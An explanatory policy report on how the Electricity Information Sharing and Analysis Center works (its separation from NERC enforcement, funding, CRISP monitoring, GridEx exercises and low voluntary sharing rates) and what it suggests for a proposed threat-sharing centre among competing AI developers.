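# The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center as a model for sharing threat intelligence among rival AI developers

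## What is an information-sharing centre, and why is one proposed for AI developers?

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a body through which organisations in an industry warn each other about attacks and weaknesses. North American power companies have one, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), and in July 2025 the US government proposed one for artificial intelligence.

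Suppose a security analyst at a power company notices on Monday morning that three employees have opened the same email attachment, and that their computers have since been contacting an unfamiliar internet address. By the afternoon the analyst has worked out what the attachment does, cleaned the machines and blocked the address. On Tuesday the attackers use the same email, attachment and address against twenty other power companies. If those companies learn the address on Monday night, each can block it in a few minutes. Otherwise each has to discover the attack for itself, and some will discover it late.

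The first company has little to gain directly from warning the others, since it has already dealt with its own problem. It also has something to lose, because warning them means admitting that someone got in. An ISAC tries to make sharing easy and safe enough that companies do it anyway, because they expect someone else to warn them next time.

The company would pass on threat intelligence, meaning information about who is attacking, how, and with what signs, in a form that lets others defend themselves. The address is an indicator, a technical sign of an attack that another defender can search for, such as an internet address, an account pattern or a piece of code. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, uses the wider term "threat information", which also includes attackers' habitual methods, security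 alerts and recommended settings for security tools. Indicators can go out of date quickly. An attacker can rent a new address within the hour, so the indicator from Monday may be worthless by Wednesday. Methods take longer to change, so a description of them stays useful for longer, but it also tends to reveal more about the victim, such as which system the attackers reached and why the defences there failed.

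Sharing saves the next victim some work, and it has other benefits too. Johnson and colleagues point out that a second company that sees the same address confirms the first report, and that several reports together can reveal a campaign against a whole industry. A company that acts on a warning also gives some protection to others, including those that never reported anything, because it closes off a route the attack might have used to spread.

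### Where ISACs came from

The idea dates from *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63*, which President Bill Clinton signed on 22 May 1998. The directive concerned critical infrastructure, the systems that the economy and the government cannot do without, such as telecommunications, energy, banking, transport and water. Many of these systems had once been separate, but by 1998 they had become automated and interlinked. Clinton wanted the country to be able to protect them from deliberate attack within five years. He also wanted to avoid new regulation where possible, preferring market incentives and voluntary participation by companies.

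Clinton authorised the FBI to build a National Infrastructure Protection Center, which would issue warnings and investigate crimes. Officials were also to "strongly encourage" the owners of infrastructure to create a private centre, the ISAC, which the companies would design in consultation with the government. The ISAC could gather reports from companies, analyse them, remove sensitive details and send the results to both industry and the FBI's centre. It could also relay government warnings to industry. Companies would remain free to talk to the government directly.

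The White House wanted to model the ISAC partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Like that agency, the ISAC would have technical expertise, keep statistics on what was normal, and maintain a library of past cases. It would have no regulatory or law enforcement mission. This would appeal to companies, because one that has just suffered a break-in will hesitate to describe it to somebody with the power to fine it. The White House anticipated other worries too, and ordered studies of the legal liability companies might incur by sharing information, existing laws that stood in the way, and better protection for trade secrets.

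The directive describes a single centre, which was originally meant to operate continuously and focus on cybersecurity, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. Instead, separate centres emerged for each industry. The government asked every critical infrastructure sector to set up its own organisation, and the first appeared in 1999, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. In telecommunications, an existing coordination centre took on the role in early 2000, according to NSTAC, the president's advisory committee for that industry. Nineteen information technology companies announced the fourth ISAC in January 2001, after those for banking and finance, telecommunications and electric power, according to Nextgov's *IT firms unite to share security info* (2001).

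The electricity centre was among the first three ISACs, but it has never been the only model. Banks and technology companies, which compete for customers, formed their own at about the same time. Those centres show that rivals will join such a body, though joining is a much smaller commitment than sharing information with it.

### How a warning travels

The usual cycle has five steps: report, analysis, removal of names, alert and feedback. In the example, the power company sends its ISAC the suspicious address, a copy of the attachment and a short account of what happened. The centre's analysts compare these with other members' reports and with any information from the government. If another company saw the same address the week before and thought nothing of it, the two sightings together are evidence of a campaign.

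The analysts then remove the company's name and any details that would reveal which organisation the report came from or concerns. The result is called unattributed information. How well this protects the company depends on the size and variety of the membership. If several hundred utilities use similar equipment, a report of an attack on that equipment could have come from any of them. But if a body has only six members, each selling a distinctive product, the others may guess the source from the technical description alone. An ISAC can remove more detail to prevent this, but that makes the warning vaguer.

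Next the centre sends an alert, ideally with advice on what to do. Members search their own systems, block what they can and tell the centre what they found. Johnson and colleagues put some weight on this last step, and recommend that sharing groups have a way to correct indicators and withdraw those that turn out to be wrong. For example, if the suspicious address belongs to a cloud service that thousands of legitimate websites use, every member that blocks it will cut off its own staff from those sites.

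The E-ISAC follows this general pattern under its own rules. Unusually, its parent, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), also enforces reliability standards on the companies that report to it, whereas the 1998 directive described a non-regulatory body.

Members also need to know what they may do with an alert. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, sets out a standard in its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, under which the source of a report labels it red, amber, green or clear to show how far recipients may pass it on. The power company Enel explains in Enel CERT's *Traffic Light Protocol* that recipients of red information may not share it outside the meeting or conversation in which they received it, while clear information may go to anyone.

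Companies can also exchange indicators from machine to machine, which is faster. Two of the main standards for this, according to a security handbook from the publisher Packt, are STIX, a common format for describing threats, and TAXII, a protocol for delivering those descriptions. Johnson and colleagues recommend standard formats of this kind because they let a member's security systems take in a new indicator and act on it with less manual work.

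Information sharing differs from incident reporting, although people often confuse them. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which six large AI companies have shared threat information under an agreement since March 2025, explained the difference in its slides for NIST's workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions, and serves learning and prevention. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after something has gone wrong, usually within a deadline, and serves oversight. The Forum warned against designing a sharing scheme that accidentally triggers reporting obligations. A company that fears this will presumably have its lawyers read every warning before it goes out, which would delay warnings about attacks.

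### The proposal for AI

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell similar assistants and coding tools to the same businesses and consumers, and a customer that has built software on one company's model can often switch to another's without much trouble. They also compete for a limited pool of researchers and for the very large amounts of capital and computing power they need.

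Rival AI developers do cooperate on security in public. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than a hundred companies that signed an open letter calling for a surge in AI-powered cyber defence (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*). The signatories argued that defenders had only a narrow window before AI-powered attacks grew more sophisticated. The letter is weak evidence that these companies would share threat intelligence, because signing it revealed nothing about their own weaknesses.

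The United States federal government proposed such a centre in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July 2025. The plan's reasoning begins with critical infrastructure. As AI systems get better at writing software, they become more useful to both attackers and defenders, and many infrastructure owners have little money for defence. Adopting AI also gives those owners new weaknesses, because attackers can tamper with a model's training data or feed it deliberately misleading inputs.

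The administration therefore recommended an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across the country's critical infrastructure sectors. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, together with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The one-sentence recommendation does not specify who would be a member, who would pay, or what protection a company would have when it reported something. A companion recommendation calls for guidance for companies on AI-specific weaknesses. Another calls for federal agencies to release what they already know about such weaknesses, through existing channels where possible.

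Some of those channels were recent. In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, published a playbook for sharing information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities. CISA (2025) described the process as voluntary and set out what it would do with the information. The AI-ISAC would have gone further by creating a standing organisation, but in February 2026 it was still an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July 2026 the White House announced a separate coordination group for AI developers and providers of essential services, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

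(A private organisation has also used the name. It announced itself in October 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), and it is not the body that the government proposed.)

An ISAC for AI fits awkwardly into the system that grew out of the 1998 directive. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive noted in July 2025 that an AI ISAC would be the first not tied to a particular sector. AI was still not a designated critical infrastructure sector in August 2026, when *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a new call to make it one. Under the 1998 arrangement, each sector had a lead agency in government, but AI developers had no such standing.

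There are two different ideas of what an AI information-sharing centre would do. The AI-ISAC described in the Action Plan would spread warnings across hospitals, banks, utilities and other infrastructure operators. AI developers would supply some of the information, and most recipients would be their customers or potential customers. The other idea is a closed body in which frontier developers warn one another, which is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum does. The two are easily confused. In February 2026, Cybersecurity Dive described the planned AI-ISAC as a centre "for the AI industry" that would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government on their findings.

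The difference affects what anyone can safely share. Suppose one developer finds a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and it probably works on rivals' models too. A warning to thousands of infrastructure operators has to be fairly general, since sending them all the exact text would very likely leak it to attackers. Rival developers need the exact text so they can test their own models the same day and start on a fix. But they are also the companies best placed to profit if customers decide the first developer's model is unsafe.

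IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, responded to the Action Plan with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, in which it argued for using existing centres. This argument is strong if the aim is to warn banks and utilities, which already have ISACs, but weaker if the aim is for a small group of developers to exchange details that they would not want a wider membership to see.

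The E-ISAC is relevant mainly to the closed body, since it too connects companies in one industry. But it developed among companies that seldom compete for customers. A utility that admits to a break-in may face embarrassment and awkward questions, but its customers generally cannot switch to another utility, whereas an AI developer's customers can switch to a rival. If power companies report to the E-ISAC because its rules protect them, AI developers could adopt similar rules and hope for a similar result. But if power companies report because they lose no business by doing so, the same rules might achieve much less among AI developers.

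## How does the E-ISAC work?

The E-ISAC is a department of NERC, which set it up in 1999 at the request of the US energy secretary, a year after Clinton's directive. Its analysts receive reports of both physical and cyber threats, such as gunfire at transformers and stolen passwords.

The E-ISAC takes confidential reports from companies that its parent organisation, NERC, can penalise. The reason for this arrangement is mostly historical. When the centre started at NERC in 1999, NERC was a voluntary industry association with no power to fine anyone. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 then led to mandatory standards backed by penalties from 2007. On the Act's twentieth anniversary, NERC's president, Jim Robb, praised it for "improving reliability dramatically", according to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for publicly owned utilities. But the Act also gave utilities a reason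 to be careful about what they told the E-ISAC. Penalties for breaking a standard can now exceed $1 million a day, and an honest account of a break-in will often include something the utility failed to do.

### Who runs it

The E-ISAC's chief executive, Michael Ball, and the vice presidents who run its intelligence work and member relations are all NERC staff. A Member Executive Committee of utility executives guides the centre's work, and NERC's board of trustees oversees it. The trustees are independent of the utilities, so the industry has strong influence over the E-ISAC but doesn't control it.

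The same trustees also adopt the standards that NERC enforces. The agenda in NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) covers both jobs in one session. On 17 June the board was due to hear from Doug Cannon, who chairs the Member Executive Committee, and then to vote on standards for physical security and for monitoring activity inside utilities' networks. Utilities send the E-ISAC confidential reports on both subjects.

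According to Grid Monitor's *12/10/2025 Member Representatives Committee Meeting Summary* (2025), the board created an Engagement and Outreach Committee in December 2025 to coordinate between NERC and the E-ISAC. It also retired its Technology and Security Committee, whose duties went to other committees.

### Who pays for it

Most of the E-ISAC's money comes from a compulsory charge, although the E-ISAC is sometimes called "member-funded", which suggests voluntary subscriptions. Each year NERC draws up a budget that includes the E-ISAC. NERC's board and then the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of interstate electricity, must approve it. NERC then divides the cost among the companies that supply electricity, broadly in proportion to how much their customers use. A utility's share does not depend on whether it reads the E-ISAC's alerts or sends in reports.

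On 11 August 2026, California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid, issued its *Preliminary NERC/WECC Charge Settlement Statements and Invoices for Assessment Year 2027* (2026). Companies that schedule power on that grid could find the charge on their bills under code 6490, which covers both NERC and the regional reliability body for the western grid. Utilities generally recover such costs from their customers, so households and businesses end up paying for the E-ISAC.

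The charges are rising quickly. In their July 2026 response to NERC's draft plan for 2027, three public power groups calculated that NERC's charges would reach $153 million in 2029, up from $78 million in 2022 (American Public Power Association, *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget*, 2026). NERC planned to raise them by 10.3% a year from 2027 to 2029, which implies about $114 million in 2026 and $126 million in 2027. The charges fund all of NERC's work, including writing and enforcing standards, and the E-ISAC receives only part of them.

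The groups did not object to more spending on security where NERC could justify it, but they asked NERC to keep the annual increases slightly below 10%, partly by rebuilding its financial reserves more slowly, and to say what improvement it expected from each major investment. They also suspected some duplication in cybersecurity, because NERC wanted to expand its threat intelligence and AI security work while federal agencies were making similar investments.

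Because funding is compulsory, no utility can leave the others to pay for the analysts. But a utility can still free ride on the others' reports by reading every alert and reporting nothing itself. Compulsory funding also removes a useful test of quality. Members of an ISAC funded by subscriptions can stop paying if they find its warnings useless, whereas a dissatisfied utility has to complain to NERC or FERC and keep paying in the meantime.

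NERC's finances also include money from fines. When FERC accepted the 2026 budgets, it approved a waiver to NERC's rules on the use of penalty funds, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Accepts 2026 ERO Budgets, Approves Waiver*. A utility that has just suffered a break-in might therefore wonder whether its report will stay with the analysts.

### The Code of Conduct

NERC's answer is a Code of Conduct for its staff. The case for having one is easiest to see with an invented incident.

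At 2:40 one morning, someone uses a maintenance contractor's account to log in to a substation's security cameras from an unfamiliar internet address. The utility's security analyst notices at breakfast and blocks the address. The contractor turns out to have left three weeks ago, but their login for the substation's control equipment still works, although nobody has used it. NERC's standards generally give a utility 24 hours to remove a departing worker's remote access to important control systems, so the utility has probably violated them.

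The intruder can easily switch to a new address, so other utilities would benefit most from knowing that someone is trying the accounts of former contractors. But that fact also points directly to the probable violation.

Under the code, E-ISAC staff may not tell NERC's enforcement staff, directly or through a colleague, about possible violations they come across in their work. So if the analyst realises from the report that the utility has broken a standard, the analyst has to keep quiet about it.

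Enforcement staff also may not ask E-ISAC analysts whether a utility has reported anything. Without this ban, even an analyst's refusal to answer might reveal something, especially if the analyst normally answered "no" when a utility had reported nothing.

The separation has to extend beyond NERC's offices, because NERC delegates much of its day-to-day enforcement to six regional bodies. NERC and these bodies together are known as the ERO Enterprise. In its *Information Sharing Guide* (2026), the E-ISAC promises utilities that the code separates the centre from the enforcement functions of the whole enterprise. The regional bodies also have close ties to the industry. The *Finance and Audit Committee Agenda* (2026) of ReliabilityFirst, one of the six, lists committee members from Exelon, Duke Energy and other power companies.

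The utility still has to close the contractor's account and meet any duty to disclose the lapse, and an inspector who later goes through its access records may find the problem. The code only ensures that the inspector doesn't learn of it from the report to the E-ISAC. This limited protection is probably the one that matters most when a utility's lawyer asks whether sending a voluntary report will make things worse.

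#### What counts as protected information

The code covers "protected information", which is broadly what utilities give the E-ISAC voluntarily. It excludes anything a utility has to report, including compulsory reports to the E-ISAC.

FERC ordered NERC to widen compulsory reporting of cyber incidents, and NERC responded with the standard CIP-008-6. Utilities covered by it must report to both the E-ISAC and the Department of Homeland Security any compromise or attempted compromise of the electronic perimeter around their important control systems, or of the systems that control and monitor access to that perimeter. They generally have to report a successful compromise within an hour of recognising it, and an attempt by the end of the next day.

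This rule doesn't cover the invented login, because the intruder reached only the cameras, which are outside the perimeter. The utility's report is voluntary, and the code protects it. If the intruder had tried to use the same account to get into the control equipment, the utility would probably have had to report the attempt, and that report would not have been protected information.

So the code tends not to protect information about serious incidents. Given the exclusion, the trade site HSToday overstated the protection when it said that the E-ISAC protects all the information it receives and never shares it with enforcement staff. A utility that relied on that claim could find that information it had shared was not protected.

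The exclusion does utilities less harm than it might seem to, because NERC can already demand the compulsory report, so protecting the E-ISAC's copy would keep little from NERC. Compulsory reports are also short. Under CIP-008-6, they must give the effect of the incident, the method of attack and how far the attacker got or tried to get. The utility can add the suspicious address, a copy of the malicious code or an account of which defences failed. These additions are often the most useful part for other companies, and they should still count as protected information because they are voluntary. A utility would be sensible to send them separately, so that nobody has to work out later which sentences were voluntary.

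#### Who may see the name

The code limits attributed information, meaning reports that still identify the company, to five classes of recipient. Everyone else can receive only the unattributed version. This limit is separate from the rule that keeps reports from enforcement staff, which would not by itself stop others at NERC from reading them.

NERC supports these rules with physical and technical barriers. E-ISAC staff work in locked rooms that enforcement staff cannot freely enter, and they keep reports on separate computer systems. The E-ISAC's *Guide for Information Sharing* (2019) described the same approach, with a secure portal for members and "physical and logical separation from NERC". (Logical separation means that an employee in one department has no access to another's files, even if the two share a building or network.) The barriers also guard against honest mistakes. An enforcement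 officer who searches NERC's files for a utility's name shouldn't find its E-ISAC reports among the results.

Staff must certify each year that they are following the code, and those who break the rules face sanctions. A log of disclosures gives anyone investigating a leak a place to start. These measures work better against carelessness than against someone determined to leak. An employee who mentions a utility's name over lunch is unlikely to log it, and punishing the employee afterwards would not make the name secret again.

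The barriers between the E-ISAC and enforcement also end at the top of NERC, where president Jim Robb and the board oversee both. Utilities have to trust them to respect the separation even when it is inconvenient, for example after a blackout that an earlier report might help to explain. Utilities would not need this trust if the E-ISAC were completely independent, but it would then need another source of money.

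NERC can also use what the E-ISAC learns when it decides which new standards to write. This worried FERC enough for NERC to offer reassurance that the practice did not breach companies' confidentiality, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing*. But that reassurance was about names. If thirty utilities reported trouble with old contractor accounts, NERC could respond with a stricter and more expensive rule without naming any of them. All thirty would then have to pay to comply, as would every utility that reported nothing. This deters reporting less than a fine would, because the cost falls on everyone and one more report would hardly change it.

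### What happens to the report

On the morning after the login, only the utility knows what happened. Its analyst must first decide whether the incident has to be reported. For attempted break-ins this is partly a matter of judgement, because CIP-008-6 leaves each company to write its own criteria for what counts as an attempt. Someone at the utility, quite possibly a lawyer, concludes that an intruder looking at cameras doesn't qualify.

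The utility can then keep quiet or make a voluntary report. In its 2026 guide, the E-ISAC encourages utilities to report a wide range of events, many of which look minor in isolation. These include drones near facilities, vandalism, threats against staff, attempted entry, the failure of monitoring or communications systems, and odd behaviour in control systems that coincides with a physical security event. An intruder who watches a substation's cameras might be planning to go there in person, so the analyst asks the local crew to check the fence, then sends the report through the E-ISAC's portal.

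At this point the E-ISAC's analysts see the utility's name. They need it because reports are usually incomplete and someone has to call back to ask, for example, whether the intruder watched live video or downloaded recordings, and which other sites the contractor worked at. The analysts also search earlier reports and find that two more utilities have seen the same address in the past week. They now know the names of all three utilities, but the utilities do not learn about one another unless they agree to it.

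NERC's enforcement staff don't see the report or the name, even though the report contains a probable violation. Others at NERC see the name only if they belong to one of the permitted classes.

The E-ISAC might next ask the government about the address, since an intelligence agency may know who uses it. It can give the government unattributed, aggregated information, for instance that three utilities in a week have seen logins from one address using the accounts of former contractors. It can tell other industries the same thing, since the contractor may also have worked for gas or water companies. A utility that sends a report should therefore expect its substance to spread well beyond the power sector, and should rely on the E-ISAC to withhold the utility's name.

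The government may instead learn the utility's name from the utility itself. If the intruder had attacked the control equipment, the utility would have had to report directly to Homeland Security, and officials there would have known its name from the start. The utility might also call the FBI. The code governs what NERC's staff do with a report, not what the utility tells other people.

Before sending the alert, the E-ISAC's analysts have to decide how much to take out. They can easily remove the utility's name, but deciding whether to identify the contractor is harder. Suppose the contractor's firm works for only four utilities, all in the same state. Naming the firm would let many readers guess where the attack happened. But the other three utilities most need the warning, and they won't know to check if the alert mentions only "a maintenance contractor". The analysts can ask the first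 utility for permission to name the firm, or speak to the other three privately, though a private call would also give those three a strong hint about where the attack happened.

In this case the utility prefers to leave the firm out. Members receive an alert that lists the address and the approximate time of the logins, describes the use of former contractors' accounts, and recommends checking that such accounts no longer work. They learn that the information came from a utility but not which one. A day later another member finds the address in its own records and reports it, and the E-ISAC updates the alert. The E-ISAC's analysts now know four names, none of which they have shared with the wider membership.

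Members decide for themselves how to respond to a warning like this. NERC also issues formal alerts under its own rules, and these can be much more demanding. A Level 3 alert is closer to an instruction than to the advice in an E-ISAC bulletin. In April 2026, NERC's board approved one about data centres and other large computing loads, after sudden disconnections that planners had failed to predict. It set out "essential actions" for several kinds of grid company, along with questions to establish whether they had carried them out.

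### CRISP: watching the traffic directly

The system described so far depends on someone at the utility noticing an attack, recognising that it matters and deciding to report it. The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) depends much less on this, because participating utilities allow monitoring equipment where their networks connect to the internet. The E-ISAC manages the programme with the Department of Energy, and participants pay for it separately from the compulsory charge that funds most of the E-ISAC's work.

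The equipment monitors traffic between the utility and the internet and sends encrypted data about it to analysts at a Department of Energy laboratory. The analysts look for signs of attack, using government intelligence and data from all the participants. If a computer at one utility contacts an address linked to a foreign intelligence service, the analysts can warn that utility, which may not have known anything was wrong. The E-ISAC can then send its wider membership a version of the warning that doesn't name the utility.

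This has two big advantages over waiting for reports. The government's own analysts do the searching, so they can look for indicators that the government considers too secret to give to hundreds of companies. A utility also decides only once to take part, and sharing is the default once the equipment is running. With reports, it has to decide again after each embarrassing incident, when its lawyers are likely to be most cautious.

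CRISP data might have shown the intruder at the substation as a connection from a suspicious address, if the cameras sent their traffic through the monitored part of the network. It would have been much less likely to show that the account belonged to a former contractor. Someone at the utility had to find that out and choose to report it. So CRISP is good for finding indicators but less useful for learning why an attack succeeded, and it doesn't replace voluntary reports.

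CRISP also requires participants to trust the centre with much more than reporting does. A utility chooses what to put in a report, but a monitoring device may pick up things that the utility hasn't noticed or would rather not discuss. The utility can limit this to some extent through the terms on which it joins, but it cannot review each observation before it is sent. The fee is another obstacle for many utilities, particularly small ones that already pay for the E-ISAC through the compulsory charge and have few security staff to act on what CRISP finds.

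### GridEx: practising for an attack

Every two years the E-ISAC also runs GridEx, an exercise in which utilities and government agencies respond to a simulated attack on the grid. The scenario combines cyber and physical attacks and gets steadily worse over about two days. Participants mostly play from their workplaces and can adapt the scenario to their own equipment. Senior executives and officials hold a separate discussion about decisions that would reach their level, such as how to allocate scarce equipment or what to tell the public.

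A typical event in the exercise might begin with a control room losing the ability to monitor several substations. Its staff have to work out whether the cause is a fault or an attack, keep the power on if they can, and decide whom to call. The E-ISAC's analysts also practise, by receiving simulated reports and sending out simulated alerts. The exercise can expose ordinary problems, such as the employee with the password to the E-ISAC's portal being on holiday, or three people at the utility each thinking somebody else was responsible for reporting.

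Afterwards NERC uses participants' comments to recommend improvements, according to HSToday, which also reported that industry and government participation had risen steadily since the programme began. That growth suggests that utilities find GridEx worthwhile, and staff who have worked with the E-ISAC in an exercise will probably call it more readily in a real emergency. The growth is less useful for judging whether utilities will admit to real weaknesses, because everyone in GridEx knows that the attack is invented and no company has anything to hide.

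## How much do utilities share, and is it because they do not compete?

According to the E-ISAC's own figures, only 10% of its more than 1,200 active member organisations shared information voluntarily in 2019. These roughly 120 organisations wrote the voluntary reports that the other members could read. Nine sent more than ten reports, and the ten most active supplied almost half of the total, so losing two or three of the busiest would have noticeably reduced voluntary reporting.

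Those figures are old, but the E-ISAC does not appear to have published the same breakdown for any recent year. The newer public numbers measure other things, such as membership. Ball (2025), the centre's chief executive, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Michael Ball* that the centre served over 1,900 member and partner organisations, and that its membership represented more than 85% of the electricity meters in North America. Both figures include utilities that only read the alerts.

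Members also shared more than 4,500 physical security incidents with the E-ISAC in 2024, according to the *2024 Threat Intelligence Year In Review* from NRECA, the trade association for electric cooperatives. That averages between two and three per organisation, though the distribution is probably very uneven. Under a bulk sharing programme described in the E-ISAC's 2026 guide, a utility can send a spreadsheet of all its physical incidents every week or month. Ten large utilities that each had two thefts or broken fences a week would produce about a thousand incidents a year. The total could therefore have grown a great deal since 2019 even if most members still sent nothing.

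Some of the members that send nothing may have nothing to send, so a 10% sharing rate does not mean that the other 90% of utilities are hiding something. A rural cooperative with one IT employee might go a year without noticing an attack worth reporting. Protect Our Power, which campaigns for grid security, counts about 2,800 of the 3,000 US utilities as medium-sized or small, and argues that what they know is generally of little value to the large ones. That seems too dismissive, since attackers may well try a method on a weak target first.

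### Why utilities hold back

The E-ISAC named four barriers to sharing: staff time, double data entry, reputation and fear of the regulator.

Double data entry is perhaps the easiest of these to fix. If a guard finds a hole in a substation fence and records it in the utility's own incident system, somebody has to type the same details into a second system to tell the E-ISAC, and gets no obvious benefit from doing so. The bulk programme removes this step by letting the utility export the records it already keeps. Contributors also receive a comparison with other utilities and an assessment of their own risks. This gives a utility a self-interested reason to take part, which an ordinary alert does not.

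The E-ISAC has made less visible progress with cyber reports. Its automated service, ESSIX, sends indicators directly to members' security tools, which mainly saves work for the recipients. A utility that has been hacked still needs someone to work out what happened and decide which details would help others. The centre tries to make reporting easier by accepting incomplete reports by phone or email and letting the utility fill in the rest later.

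The E-ISAC lets members post on its portal without attribution to ease worries about reputation. This does little for a utility when the local news has reported the incident, as it might after gunfire at a substation.

Fear of the regulator has been harder to deal with. The 2026 guide includes the question of whether sharing information will trigger regulatory or enforcement action. The E-ISAC answers by repeating its promise of separation, adding that it does not conduct compliance reviews, and reminding members that a voluntary report does not replace a compulsory one. This is accurate, but a cautious lawyer would notice that the answer does not include a plain "no".

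### Distrust of NERC

The E-ISAC was already trying to get utilities to share more in 2018, when it was also expanding. Sobczak (2018) reported in *Grid monitor gambles on more utility information-sharing* that its budget had risen 18% to $21.9 million, that it had spent about a million dollars rebuilding its portal, and that it planned to more than double its staff to 52 within five years. Bill Lawrence, who ran the centre, wanted it to become a "world-class, trusted source" for the industry. He needed data from hundreds of utilities to do that, but many of them worried that a frank report might come up in a NERC audit, even though the locked doors, separate networks and Code of Conduct were already in place.

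So the E-ISAC invited some of the doubters' peers to visit. It ran a pilot with the Large Public Power Council, whose members in 2019 were the country's 27 largest state-owned and municipal utilities (Joint Trade Associations, 2019). In late January 2018, security staff from several public power companies visited the centre's offices in Washington. Michael Fish of the Salt River Project, a large Arizona utility, told Sobczak that he had no trust issues himself, but thought people would share more comfortably once they understood the separation. Kenneth Carnes of the New York Power Authority was also enthusiastic.

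The security managers who travelled to Washington to learn about information sharing probably favoured it already, and they may still have needed approval for each report from lawyers who did not attend. The E-ISAC's 2019 figures show little sign of a large increase in sharing, but one pilot with a small group of utilities could hardly have changed the total much in a year.

In return for sharing, the utilities also hoped to get more of what the government knew, and the E-ISAC employed analysts with the security clearances to see it. Fish said he needed to know what the threat was and how it worked, but did not need the most secret part, which was usually the attacker's identity. This exchange may do more to encourage participation than reassurance does, because it gives the utility a benefit to weigh against the risk.

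Patrick Miller, a security consultant, thought the E-ISAC needed a more drastic change. "We're calling it 'sharing,' but what's volunteered is very little," he told Sobczak. He suggested taking the centre out of NERC and copying US aviation's confidential reporting system. NASA runs that system for the Federal Aviation Administration, so people in aviation can report their mistakes to an agency that does not regulate them.

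Five years later, the same fear still affected what utilities shared. In June 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a voluntary successor to a commission that Congress had set up, found that utilities' in-house lawyers sometimes advised them to withhold information from the E-ISAC because of possible liability, Utility Dive reported. The group considered separating the centre from NERC but concluded that the centre would probably lose important funding and relationships. It called the problem "an obstacle without an obvious solution". Ron Fabela, of the security firm Xona Systems, suggested that CISA could run the centre instead, but doubted that federal agencies could keep up with what companies had built for themselves.

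NERC responded that its safeguards had worked "effectively and without fail". Tom Alrich, a security consultant, also thought the worry was exaggerated, and pointed out that NERC had built a physical wall through its Washington office. But he agreed with the commission that there was no good solution.

NERC may be right about its record and still fail to persuade utilities' lawyers. A lawyer who approves a voluntary report exposes the utility to a small chance of a large fine, while most of the benefit goes to other companies. If the lawyer advises against reporting and another utility is later attacked, nobody will trace the attack back to that advice. Stricter separation between the E-ISAC and NERC's enforcement staff reduces the chance of a fine but doesn't give the lawyer a reason to approve the report.

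### Do utilities compete?

Most households and small businesses in North America buy electricity from a single local supplier, and many of those suppliers are non-profits. Three trade associations, APPA, EEI and NRECA (2019), count about 2,000 community-owned, non-profit utilities in the US, which make 15% of electricity sales, and another 831 local cooperatives, which belong to their customers. Together these make up most US utilities, though investor-owned companies serve most customers. An investor-owned utility usually has its own territory too, so a break-in at a neighboring utility brings it no new business.

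Texas and roughly a dozen other states are exceptions because they let many customers choose who sells them electricity. The retailer they choose buys power and sends the bills, but one local company still owns the poles and wires. A household in Dallas that switches retailer keeps the same wires, substations and repair crews. A retailer might well lose customers if attackers stole their bank details, but the company that runs the substations could suffer a much more dangerous attack without losing any.

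Power plant owners compete more directly, because in much of the country they sell into wholesale markets, but they also sit on the same committees. In February 2026, NERC appointed people from Calpine and Invenergy to its Reliability and Security Technical Committee to represent merchant generators (companies that build power plants to sell electricity into the market). It also appointed someone from the electricity marketer ACES Power. Industry meetings include antitrust warnings because companies in the industry compete. NERC's board begins its meetings by pointing to antitrust guidelines. Texas RE's *Fall Standards, Security, & Reliability Workshop* (2025), held by the regional reliability body for Texas, also opened with an antitrust warning, because it brought market participants together.

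A generator has commercial secrets to protect after an attack. Suppose ransomware shuts a 500-megawatt gas plant, and its owner expects repairs to take nine days. Rivals who knew this could expect less supply and higher prices until the plant reopened, and raise their own offers. But the owner can keep the repair date secret and still explain that the attackers got in through a particular remote-access product. Other plants need that explanation to defend themselves, and it is worth little to a trader. Wholesale buyers also choose mainly on price, so few would avoid the plant because of a past security failure.

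The premise that utilities do not compete is roughly right for the purposes of information sharing. Some power companies compete, but they rarely lose customers by admitting to an attack. However, the E-ISAC's record does not support the further claim that companies in this position will share freely. Nine in ten of its members did not do so in 2019, although most of them had no rival who could have used the information. By contrast, 59% of the members of the retail and hospitality ISAC, many of which compete for customers, shared intelligence in 2025, according to RH-ISAC's *Year in Review 2025*. The two centres may count sharing differently, and the years are far apart, so the size of the gap means little. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition largely decides whether companies share. Companies without competitors have one less reason not to report, but reporting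 still takes staff time and involves lawyers, and they still have little incentive to help strangers.

### Shared wires

Being physically connected gives utilities another reason to care about each other's security. Supply and demand must stay balanced from moment to moment across each of the continent's large interconnections. When one company's equipment fails, power shifts to other lines, which can overload and shut down in turn. In August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio, with power lines touching trees and a broken alarm system, spread and cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

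The sudden data-centre disconnections that led to NERC's 2026 alert were smaller disturbances of the same kind. NERC has analysed many such events since 2022, in both the Eastern and Texas interconnections. Each time, grid operators had to deal with the effects of something that happened at a site they did not run, though none of these events was an attack.

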